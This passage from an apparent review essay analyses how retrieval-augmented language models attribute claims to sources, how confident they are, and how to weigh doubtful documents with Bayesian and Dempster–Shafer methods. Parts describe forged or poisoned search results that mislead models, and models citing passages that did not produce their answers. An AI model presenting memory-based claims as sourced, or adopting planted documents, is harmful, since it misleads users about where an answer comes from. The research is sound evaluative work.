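I doubt that this shows much hidden influence. The score is

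influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations),

and a change in words need not be a change in meaning. "Yes" and "Yes, both men were American" share only one of five distinct words, so the change would count as 0.8 even though the answer is the same. The average score in the example was 0.97 out of a possible 1, which means that deleting almost any passage replaced nearly all of the wording. Even the cited article that *ProvenAI* classified as weak must have scored at least 0.65, since the average could not otherwise be so high. The small model's wording may simply have been unstable. A better measure would compare the facts in the two answers, or the probability of the original answer before and after each deletion, as ContextCite does.

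### Looking for a cheaper test

Substitution requires the model to answer every question twice. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether ten scores that need less computation could identify the claims that came from memory. They compared the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

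| What the score measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, measured over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of deleting passages or using them alone | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to a separate checking model | 0.51 |

The table omits one method, whose mean was below 0.5. The researchers also ran ContextCite itself on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. ContextCite is meant to measure how much a sentence contributes to a statement, so the score isn't a fault in the method, but it shows that contribution is a poor guide to where a statement came from.

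The best scores compare the model's predictions with and without the passages. If the model already gives "1977" a high probability without the passages, adding them changes little, and the claim is more likely to have come from memory. To use such a score, a system must first identify which number to examine. When it scanned every number in an answer instead, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

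The more basic problem is that a model can be able to produce a value without the passage and still take it from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when the passages contained a false value, it repeated the false value in 191 of those cases. The score detects whether the model could produce the value without the passages, not whether it did so when answering, and Abbas and colleagues rightly treat this difference as the main unsolved problem.

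### Why did the support checkers fail?

Abbas and colleagues tested four support checkers, which are models that estimate whether one text implies another, and found a mean AUROC of 0.53. This poor result needs a different explanation from the one they give. They argue that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

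That argument is plausible for ordinary answers, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. No cited passage could agree with a claim from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited text contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A program that searched the cited text for the number would have reached an AUROC of about 0.98. The checker instead gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.329 against 0.214.

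A likelier explanation is that the checkers gave too little weight to numbers. In one case, the edited passages gave 1952 for the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the model answered 1977. The title, actor and subject all matched, and only the year differed. The checkers may also have given higher scores to statements that are true in the real world. This could explain why claims from the passages scored lower, since many were absurd, such as the claim that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

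Other research has found the same weakness. In *TabVer* (2024), researchers added 1 to the numbers in claims that fact-checking systems had correctly accepted. Two comparison systems still accepted 63.4% and 57.7% of the altered claims, while the researchers' own system accepted 36.3%. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a model that checked statements against clinical trial reports. When the researchers changed the length of a treatment cycle in one report, the model still labelled the statement as supported, even when the new number made no sense. *NumPert* (2025) found that all the leading models it tested were highly vulnerable to altered numbers.

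*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that further training on altered claims substantially reduces this weakness in models. An operator can also use ordinary software to extract the dates and amounts from a claim and compare them with the cited passage. This check takes very little computation and would catch the mismatch if the answer gives 2027 and the letter gives 2025.

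In post-rationalisation, the cited passage usually gives the same value as the claim, so better number checking would not show that the claim came from memory. Abbas and colleagues may well be right, then, that support checkers can't detect a claim's origin in ordinary use. They could test this by using the edited passages only to label where each claim came from, then running the checkers on the original answers and passages.

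### When a warning is worth giving

A system with an imperfect detector must decide whether to warn the reader that a claim may not have come from its cited source. Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory divided by the cost of a false warning. Precision is the share of warnings that are right. With precision P, the average gain per warning, measured in units of one false warning, is

cP − (1 − P),

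which is positive only if P > 1 / (1 + c).

If a miss and a false warning are equally harmful, c is 1 and more than half of the warnings must be right. None of the six models reached this level, so warnings would have done more harm than good. Qwen2.5-14B had the highest precision, at 45%. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false warning, the required precision falls to 25%. At that ratio, the best policy reduced total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three.

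Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector is not accurate enough to act on. I agree for many uses, but this depends on c, which can be very large. A false warning might take the buyer a minute to check by rereading the letter, while a wrong date could lose them an entire shipment. If 8.2% of claims come from memory, as for Qwen2.5-7B, and c is above about 11, then under the formula it is better to put a warning on every claim, which makes the detector unnecessary.

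The formula assumes that each false warning does the same harm however many there are, which is unrealistic because readers would soon ignore a warning that accompanied every claim. The system would do better to reserve the substitution test for claims with serious consequences. For example, it could rerun the question with an altered date before the buyer places a large order, but skip the test for a question about the supplier's opening hours.

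### Larger models and similar records

Abbas and colleagues measured only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models may rely on memory more often. But the largest model also most often reported the planted value and objected to it, so the rates for current systems may be higher or lower. The scores that need less computation require access to a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. Substitution requires only control over the passages, so an operator, or an auditor with the same control, could run it on a closed model.

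In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) gave models the same information about a company along with between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. With enough unrelated text, the models could still retrieve a disclosure about the company's risks when asked, but the disclosure no longer measurably affected their investment judgements. More capable models could handle more unrelated text before this gap appeared, but it still appeared, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Restating the disclosure in a structured form next to the decision restored its influence. A tester who checks only whether the model can find the withdrawal notice could therefore pass a system that ignores the notice when it judges whether the certificate is valid.

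A claim can also come from the wrong retrieved document. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test by the AI company Seekr with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5%. When the prompt also contained similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. These drops amount to eight and four questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the system had to search all the statements, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1% and 30.4%, mostly because the search selected the wrong statement.

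The buyer could face the same problem if the supplier has three factories, each with its own certificate. The model might cite the letter about the right factory but take the date from a letter about another. The standard substitution test would not reveal this, because it changes the value everywhere. A tester could instead give each letter its own false date, such as 2028, 2029 and 2030. The date in the answer would then show which letter the model had used. The false dates would not introduce a new conflict, because the genuine letters already contain different dates.

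## Calculating how much doubt about a source should lower confidence

Even if the substitution test shows that the model took the date from the regulator's letter, the buyer still has to decide how much to trust the date, since the letter may be forged or the regulator may be mistaken. Probability theory can combine these doubts into one figure if somebody can supply the numbers.

The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence) by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If a claim is as likely as not, its odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded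 Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), treat the likelihood ratio as a natural measure of relevance in US law, which defines relevant evidence as evidence that makes a fact more or less probable.

### Evidence that passes through doubtful links

David Schum spent decades studying evidence that supports a conclusion only through several uncertain steps, which he called cascaded inference. When a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the jury has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there indicates guilt. Let D be the defendant's presence. Suppose the witness reports D with probability u if it happened and v if it did not, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The likelihood ratio of the testimony is then

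LR = [P(D | guilty)(u − v) + v] / [P(D | innocent)(u − v) + v].

The formula implies that a report of an unusual event needs a better witness to carry the same weight. Suppose the witness has u = 0.9 and v = 0.05. If D has probability 0.40 when the defendant is guilty and 0.10 when the defendant is innocent, the testimony has a ratio of 2.9. If those probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01, D is still four times as probable given guilt, but the ratio is only 1.4, because false reports now make up most of the reports of D.

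Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes how he and Jay Kadane applied this kind of analysis to 395 items of evidence about Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed for murder in 1927. A factory worker named Peiser testified that he had looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene, but a colleague testified that Peiser had dived under a workbench when the shots began. Peiser's location has no direct bearing on who fired, but it affects u and v for his testimony. Schum calls such items ancillary evidence, and they made up 231 of the 395. A document's custody record plays the same role. It doesn't show when the certificate expires, but it helps the buyer judge the letter.

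The reseller's copy of the letter resembles hearsay, which adds links to the chain. Schum and Martin ask whether the original speaker observed the event, and whether that speaker said anything at all, since the person repeating the statement may have invented it. They also found that if the links are independent, a weak link does equal damage anywhere in the chain, so a careless reseller weakens the evidence even if the regulator was careful.

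### The regulator's letter in numbers

Suppose the buyer knows that the certificate expires on 30 June of either 2025 or 2027, and considers the two equally likely. The letter gives 2027. Four numbers determine how much it should change the buyer's mind:

- g is the probability that the passage is genuine and unaltered, judged before considering which date it gives.
- r is the chance that a genuine letter gives 2027 if that is the right year.
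- f is the chance that a genuine letter gives 2027 if that is the wrong year.
- a is the chance that a letter that is not genuine gives 2027, whichever year is right.

The last number comes from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, in which the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser. The user doesn't know which. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability a, regardless of the truth. A reliable one never errs, so r = 1 and f = 0. Regulators do err, so the letter needs realistic values for both r and f.

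If 2027 is right, the passage can give that year in two ways. It may be genuine and correct, with probability gr, or not genuine and give 2027 anyway, with probability (1 − g)a. If 2027 is wrong, the corresponding probabilities are gf and (1 − g)a. Dividing one total by the other gives

LR = [gr + (1 − g)a] / [gf + (1 − g)a].

This is Schum's formula, where D stands for "the regulator wrote a letter giving 2027", u = g + (1 − g)a, and v = (1 − g)a.

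If r = 0.95, f = 0.02 and a = 0.5, a letter that is certainly genuine gives a ratio of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, which raises the probability that the date is 2027 from 0.5 to 0.979. If the probability that the letter is genuine is only g = 0.9, the ratio is 0.905/0.068 = 13.3 and the probability of 2027 rises to 0.930. A 10% doubt about the letter therefore cuts the ratio by almost three quarters and more than triples the chance that the date is wrong, from 2.1% to 7.0%.

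A more accurate regulator would hardly raise the probability. If the regulator never gave a wrong date (f = 0, with r unchanged), the ratio would be 0.905/0.05 = 18.1, and the probability 0.948. Changing f cannot raise the ratio further, because the remaining 0.05 in the denominator comes entirely from letters that are not genuine. A system that rates this source highly because it is a government regulator will therefore be overconfident unless it also considers whether the regulator sent the letter.

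Small risks in custody also add up. If a letter passes through five steps, and each has an independent 98% chance of leaving it genuine and unaltered, g is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. Multiplying is wrong if the same reseller controlled three steps, since one dishonest person could have compromised all three. The calculation also has to include the operator's own steps, such as character recognition.

### A forger who wants to deceive

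Bovens and Hartmann's model of an unreliable source, which reports at random, is reasonable for a broken thermometer but poor for a reseller with stock to sell. A reseller would forge a letter only to show that a certificate is still valid. If every forged letter gives 2027, a is 1 rather than 0.5, and with g = 0.9 the ratio falls from 13.3 to 8.1.

The reseller also has less reason to forge anything if the real letter already gives 2027. The chance that the letter is genuine then depends on the truth, so the formula needs separate values for the case where 2027 is right (subscript 1) and the case where it is wrong (subscript 0):

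LR = [g₁r + (1 − g₁)a₁] / [g₀f + (1 − g₀)a₀].

Suppose g₁ is 0.98 and g₀ is 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but if forgers always write 2027, the ratio is only 4.8 and the probability is 0.829. An operator that knew only that 90% of such letters are genuine would have calculated 0.930.

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, compare several models of doubtful sources, including one that goes back to Laplace, in which a source either tells the truth or lies on purpose. If N independent sources agree on a yes-or-no question, and each is truthful with probability t, the answer they give is right with probability

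tᴺ / [tᴺ + (1 − t)ᴺ].

With one source and t = 0.3, the result is 0.3, so the report counts against the claim. A randomiser's report can't do this, because at worst it carries no information. A liar's report is so informative because a yes-or-no question has only one false answer. If an expiry date could be any of a hundred days, knowing that the stated date is a lie would rule out only one of them.

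### Copies, second letters and contradictions

If the buyer finds a second letter with g = 0.9, and its genuineness and any errors are independent of the first letter's, the two ratios multiply to 177 and the probability rises to 0.994. If the second letter is a copy of the first, the ratio stays at 13.3, as the historians' rule on copied accounts implies.

Often nobody knows whether two documents are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second letter is only a copy. The joint ratio is then

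(0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 0.905²) / (0.1 × 0.068 + 0.9 × 0.068²) = 75.5,

less than half of 177. With a 50% chance of copying, it is 23.7. A system that has no evidence that two letters are independent should therefore give the second one little weight.

People find this hard to do by intuition. Schum and Martin had 20 people judge case evidence that included pairs of witnesses who said the same thing. When they judged each testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first (regression slopes between 0.84 and 1.16, where 1 means equal weight). When the same people estimated the separate probabilities and a formula combined them, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. Their estimates reflected the overlap between the testimonies, but they overlooked it when they combined the evidence themselves.

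Language models seem to have a similar problem. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models given no contradictory evidence favor one claim repeated in different words over independent sources. Software could group the passages by origin and calculate the ratio before the model writes the answer. But grouping them is difficult. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that embeddings rate independent reports of an event almost as similar to the original report as they rate rewrites of it, so similarity scores can't be used to distinguish confirmation from copying. Reports can also depend on each other without copying, for instance if two inspectors used the same faulty database.

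Bovens and Hartmann show that a fresh statement from the same source, unlike a copy, can be stronger evidence than a statement from a new source. In their model, a second source is better if (1 − g)(1 − a) is below one half, as it is for the letter. Otherwise the original source is better. With g = 0.2 and a = 0.1, two agreeing reports from one source have a ratio of 26, while two from separate sources have a ratio of 12. An unreliable source that answers at random and rarely gives a positive report is unlikely to give two, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable. This works only if an unreliable source would choose its answer afresh each time, unlike a forger who remembers the first lie and repeats it.

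The same calculation can include conflicting documents. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived ratios for mixtures of agreeing and conflicting reports. Suppose the operator downloads the regulator's register directly, so that g is 0.99, and the register gives 2025. With the other values unchanged, the register has a ratio of 38.1 in favour of 2025, and the letter has a ratio of 13.3 in favour of 2027. The probability of 2027 falls to 26%. The buyer should believe the register, but with far less confidence than if there were no letter.

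### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed a way to estimate how often a source is right without asking people to check its statements. Their system, RA-RAG, divides the collection by source and asks every source the same set of questions. It then works as follows:

1. Give all N sources a weight of 1.
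2. For each question, take the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. Estimate each source's reliability w as the share of its answers that match, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Set its weight to Nw − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

To answer a question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018. A third, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave November 2017, and the other three gave no answer. With six sources, the weights total 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017, the correct answer.

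Hwang and colleagues simulated sources of differing reliability for three sets of questions, with 200 questions for estimating reliability and 1,400 for testing. RA-RAG consistently beat ordinary RAG and unweighted voting. Consulting only four relevant sources out of 1,000 cut the text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy from 0.780 to 0.768.

They also tried the estimation step on two politicians and a news account on the social network X, checking claims against articles from Google News:

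| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| News account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are close, but the test was favourable. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so journalists had already investigated them, and a news search could probably find the results. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics offer fewer references for comparison, which would be a problem when checking one supplier's expiry date.

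The method also assumes that sources err independently. Suppose three of five sources copy one another and are right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while the other two are independent and right 90% of the time. The three copies form the majority in every first-round vote, so the method scores them as 100% reliable. The better sources agree with them only 58% of the time, so they score 58%, and later rounds preserve the mistake. The operator should therefore merge copies before the first vote.

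Even a correct estimate covers only part of the formula. It is a source's past success rate, so it doesn't separate honest mistakes from any forgeries that appeared under the source's name. It also can't show that someone has just taken over an account, a risk that Hwang and colleagues mention. RA-RAG selects an answer but doesn't give the probability that the answer is right.

### Leaving room for "don't know"

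A probability of 50% for 2027 can mean that the evidence is strong on both sides or that there is none. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these cases. It divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers but can leave some of it uncommitted. A passage that doesn't mention the certificate leaves all of it uncommitted.

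*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies this theory to retrieved passages. A small model, Llama-3-8B, reads each passage and gives every candidate answer a non-negative evidence score e. With M candidates, these scores define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how probable each candidate is and how much evidence supports that estimate. The belief in a candidate is e/S and the uncommitted belief is M/S, where S is the sum of all the scores plus M. If the model scores the reseller's letter 18 for 2027 and 0 for 2025, M is 2 and S is 20, so the belief in 2027 is 0.9 and the uncommitted belief is 0.1.

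Now suppose the register scores 18 for 2025. Combining the two passages means multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. The two opposing beliefs multiply to 0.81, which is the conflict, K. Each date keeps 0.09, from the case where one passage supports it and the other is uncommitted. The remaining 0.01 is uncommitted in both.

Dempster's original rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining beliefs. Each date would receive 0.47, with only 0.05 uncommitted, so the system would seem to have plenty of evidence and no need for caution. Hossain and colleagues instead add a share λ of the conflict to the uncommitted belief. With their default of λ = 0.6, the uncommitted belief is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.50, and each date receives 0.25. The system answers directly if the uncommitted belief is below 0.35, reports a disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to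 answer if it is above 0.65. At 0.50, the system would tell the buyer that the sources disagree.

Their main test used questions from the CRAG benchmark for which the retrieved passages were deliberately unreliable or contradictory. The answers came from Llama-3-70B.

| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted statement | Conflicts reported properly | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
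| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 0.245 |
| Corrective RAG, the best competitor | 45.3% | 35.2% | 0.154 |
| EvidentialRAG with Dempster's original rule | 45.6% | 31.2% | 0.195 |
| EvidentialRAG, λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 |
| EvidentialRAG, λ = 1 | 35.2% | 49.8% | 0.128 |

Keeping the conflict clearly helped, although the exact share kept mattered little above 0.6. Some of the improvement came from EvidentialRAG declining to answer more often, in 39.2% of cases against 25.1% for Corrective RAG. On ordinary CRAG questions, the two systems were about equally accurate, with 53.8% exact matches for EvidentialRAG and 54.1% for Corrective RAG. Puzzlingly, raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, which should make the system answer more readily, reduced unsupported statements to 32.1%. If the uncommitted belief were a good measure of risk, answering at higher levels of it should have caused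 more errors.

Another weakness of the fusion rule is that it combines passages one at a time, so their order affects the result. Suppose the system also retrieves a copy of the reseller's letter, with the same scores. If the order is letter, copy, register, the uncommitted belief ends at 0.54 and the system reports a disagreement. If the order is letter, register, copy, it ends at 0.19 and the system answers 2027 without reporting one. The search ranking could therefore determine whether the buyer hears about the register. The rule also counts the copy as new evidence.

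Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all passages as equally reliable and suggest adding provenance in future. Discounting is a standard way to do this. It multiplies the belief based on a source by that source's reliability and leaves the remainder uncommitted. If the buyer gives the reseller's letter only a 50% chance of being genuine, the letter's support for 2027 falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Combining this with the evidence from the register gives 0.64 for 2025, 0.06 for 2027 and 0.30 uncommitted, so the system would answer 2025.

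### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's original rule came from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh in 1984. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates that the conflict is 0.9999 and that only the tumour keeps any support, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Scaling that support up to 1 makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

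*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) sets out the usual reply, which is that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable experts, so an analyst should discount doubtful experts' opinions before combining them. The result makes sense under that assumption, because the first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, and if neither can be wrong, only the tumour is left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer, so the result comes from the zeros the doctors assigned to those two diagnoses rather than anything peculiar to Dempster's rule.

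A little doubt is enough to change the result. If each doctor's opinion has a 1% chance of being worthless, discounting gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015. R Project's *Zadeh Example* gets similar figures, 0.495 and 0.01, in a recalculation that follows a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni. *DSmT*, which advocates a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example instead of the original. He did, but the change improves the example, since no real doctor is infallible. Documents are fallible too, so a system should never set g to exactly 1. If it did, two contradictory letters, both treated as certainly genuine, could produce confidence in a third date that neither supports.

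### Where the numbers could come from

Some inputs can be measured. An operator can run its character recognition on a thousand letters with known dates and count the errors, and a regulator's published corrections give a rough idea of f. Forgery is harder to measure because undetected forgeries don't appear in the statistics.

Many systems therefore use the type of source as a substitute, as RAGShield does with its trust values. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) ranked 120 health documents in much the same way, which raised the share of suitable results in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. The method works only where labels identify the poor sources.

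A language model can also rate a document's credibility. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), such ratings had an AUROC of 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single facts. Even if the ratings rank documents well, the operator can convert a letter's rating of 8 out of 10 into a likelihood ratio only after finding out how often genuine and forged letters receive an 8. Schum argues that a judgement about a single event with no statistics should rest on ancillary evidence. A person would then estimate g from the custody record, and two careful people might reasonably choose 0.8 and 0.95.

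Such differences matter more for some inputs than for others. The table changes one value at a time, starting from g = 0.9, r = 0.95, f = 0.02, a = 0.5 and even prior odds.

| Change | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 0.930 |
| g = 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.736 |
| g = 0.99 | 38.1 | 0.974 |
| r = 0.75 | 10.7 | 0.914 |
| f = 0.04 | 10.5 | 0.913 |
| a = 0.1 | 30.9 | 0.969 |
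| a = 1 | 8.1 | 0.890 |
| Prior probability of 2027 = 10% | 13.3 | 0.597 |

The result depends heavily on the prior but barely changes if the regulator's error rate doubles. The prior and a must also be consistent with each other. If a hundred dates are equally possible, the prior for each is 1%, and a randomiser would also give any particular date 1% of the time. Combining the 1% prior with a = 0.5 would describe a forger who strongly favours that date.

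Schum warns that very small changes in an input can change a likelihood ratio drastically. This happens when a source is nearly perfect. With f = 0.001, a letter that is certainly genuine has a ratio of 950, but a 1% doubt about its genuineness reduces that to 158. A system that reports 99.9% confidence on such evidence is relying on a more precise estimate of g than anyone could make.

The buyer may not need a precise estimate, though. If an order is worthwhile only when the probability of 2027 is at least 90%, the likelihood ratio has to be at least 9, so g must be about 0.84 or more. People whose estimates of g range from 0.88 to 0.95 can still agree to place the order. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.84, the buyer should contact the regulator first.

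## Whether language models' confidence responds to the quality of their sources

The calculations for the regulator's letter required an estimate of how likely the letter is to be genuine. An operator could instead measure the model's confidence in its answer and report it to the buyer, but this would help only if the model's confidence fell when its sources were poor.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

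A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If "30 June 2027" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.68. Long answers nearly always get low probabilities this way, so many methods use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.88 here.

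Another way to measure a model's confidence is to have it answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and check whether the answers agree. EigV, a score of how much the answers differ, is 1 if ten answers all mean the same thing and 10 if they are all unrelated. Computing it doesn't require token probabilities.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates that number as text, just as it generates the date, so the number may not match either of the other measurements.

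Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and stated confidence don't measure whether a source is authentic. Token probabilities depend on how predictable the wording is given the prompt, and agreement depends on how clearly the prompt points to one answer. A forged letter with a clear date can affect both as much as a genuine one. If it is the only letter in the prompt, the model may well answer "30 June 2027" ten times out of ten and state that it is 95% confident.

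### How uncertainty should change when documents arrive

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, proposed five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds documents to the prompt. Each axiom compares the model's answer without documents to its answer with them. The last column of the table shows how the average EigV uncertainty score changed when Meta's Llama 2 answered questions from the PopQA dataset.

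| Axiom | Answer after adding documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should | EigV before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Support the answer | Fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2 | Same | Contradict the answer | Rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3 | Different | Support the new answer and contradict the old one | Fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| 4 | Different | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
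| 5 | Same | Have nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

The full study covered seven scores based on token probabilities or agreement, two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and 3,000 questions from each of three sets. With Llama 2 on PopQA, all seven scores decreased in the situations covered by axioms 1 to 4, although some decreases were not statistically significant. The scores therefore broke axioms 2 and 4. They satisfied axioms 1 and 3, but so would any score that decreased whenever documents were added. Results for axiom 5 were mixed. With Mistral-7B, the other model, all seven scores satisfied it on PopQA but not on the other two question sets.

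Averaged over all PopQA questions, Llama 2's EigV score was 4.25 without documents, 1.17 with a relevant document and 2.28 with an irrelevant one. The score barely changed when the model kept its answer, so the fall from 4.25 to 2.28 must come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. Some of the new answers may have been sensible. For example, if the model said ten times that the document doesn't mention the topic, that would count as perfect agreement.

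Soudani and colleagues also proposed a correction, which multiplies the uncertainty score by 1.20 − α, where

α = 0.05E + 0.05R₁ + 0.90R₂.

Here E measures whether the answers with and without documents agree, R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the answer given with them. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. These weights are for the best version of the correction, in which a separate fact-checking model supplies R₁ and R₂. On PopQA, the correction raised EigV's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.62 to 0.72, and raised the share of cases that satisfied axiom 2 from 7% to only 25%.

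The correction could make matters worse for the buyer, because the axioms assume that the retrieved text is trustworthy and correct. Suppose the model first guesses 2025, which is right, and changes its answer to 2027 after reading a forged letter. The letter fully supports the new answer, so R₂ is 1, E and R₁ are 0, and the correction cuts the uncertainty by 70%. Axiom 3 requires the uncertainty to fall in this case. An operator could try multiplying R₂ by the probability that the letter is genuine, which would reduce the cut to 25% if that probability were one half. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the operator would again have to estimate how likely the letter is to be genuine, which they had hoped to avoid.

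### Answers that take several searches

An agentic system may search several times before it answers, and a bad document found early can affect every later search. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) describes R2C, a method for scoring the confidence of such systems. R2C reruns the process ten times, changing one randomly chosen step each time. The change may require the model to rephrase a search query, to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful or misleading and search again, or to check its final answer against the documents. The confidence score is the share of reruns that give the original answer.

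R2C was tested on five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, with 500 questions from each of three sets. Its mean AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. A standard score based on token probabilities had a mean of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. When the systems used R2C to decide whether to answer, 80% of their decisions were right, compared with 75% with the next best score.

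R2C comes closer to source criticism than the other scores, because a model that has to set the reseller's letter aside might search again and find the regulator's register. Its reruns would then give different dates, and its confidence would fall. But if every search leads to another copy of the same forgery, all ten reruns will agree.

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an uncertainty score for questions about images, using token probabilities calculated with and without the image and the retrieved text. Its average AUROC was 0.88 on data similar to its training data. Such a score could learn the signs of a forged document only if its training examples included forgeries.

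### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence also responds poorly to bad documents. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. This calibration error averaged between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and search method. A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time would have an error of 0.4.

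They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two others. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one raised the calibration error by about a third but barely changed the models' stated confidence. Adding irrelevant passages increased their stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues reduced these errors by training models on about 2,000 examples that followed a set of rules. Under one rule, a model should answer from its own memory when the retrieved passages include false ones that contradict the rest. That may work for well-known facts, but the model would have to guess an obscure expiry date, and it would ignore the register along with the forged letter. Low confidence in the guess would be appropriate, but a system that considered where each document came from would be more useful to the buyer.

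Larger models can fail too. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, so that models could not answer from memory. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and some of OpenAI's older models had similar drops. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. They rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, although they could search and read up to 100 times. True claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false one usually appeared in one.

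This is similar to the buyer's situation, since a reseller can pay for a high position in search results. The false articles were harder to detect than most false articles outside the study, because the researchers had them written without obvious warning signs.

### Which sources models prefer

Early experiments suggested that signs of a source's quality had little effect on which answer models gave. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on paragraphs that gave conflicting answers to a question. For every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted whether the model would adopt its answer. Readability and range of vocabulary did not predict this. A forger could exploit such a model by repeating the words a buyer would probably use in a question.

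In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, product or place. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured any named source over none.

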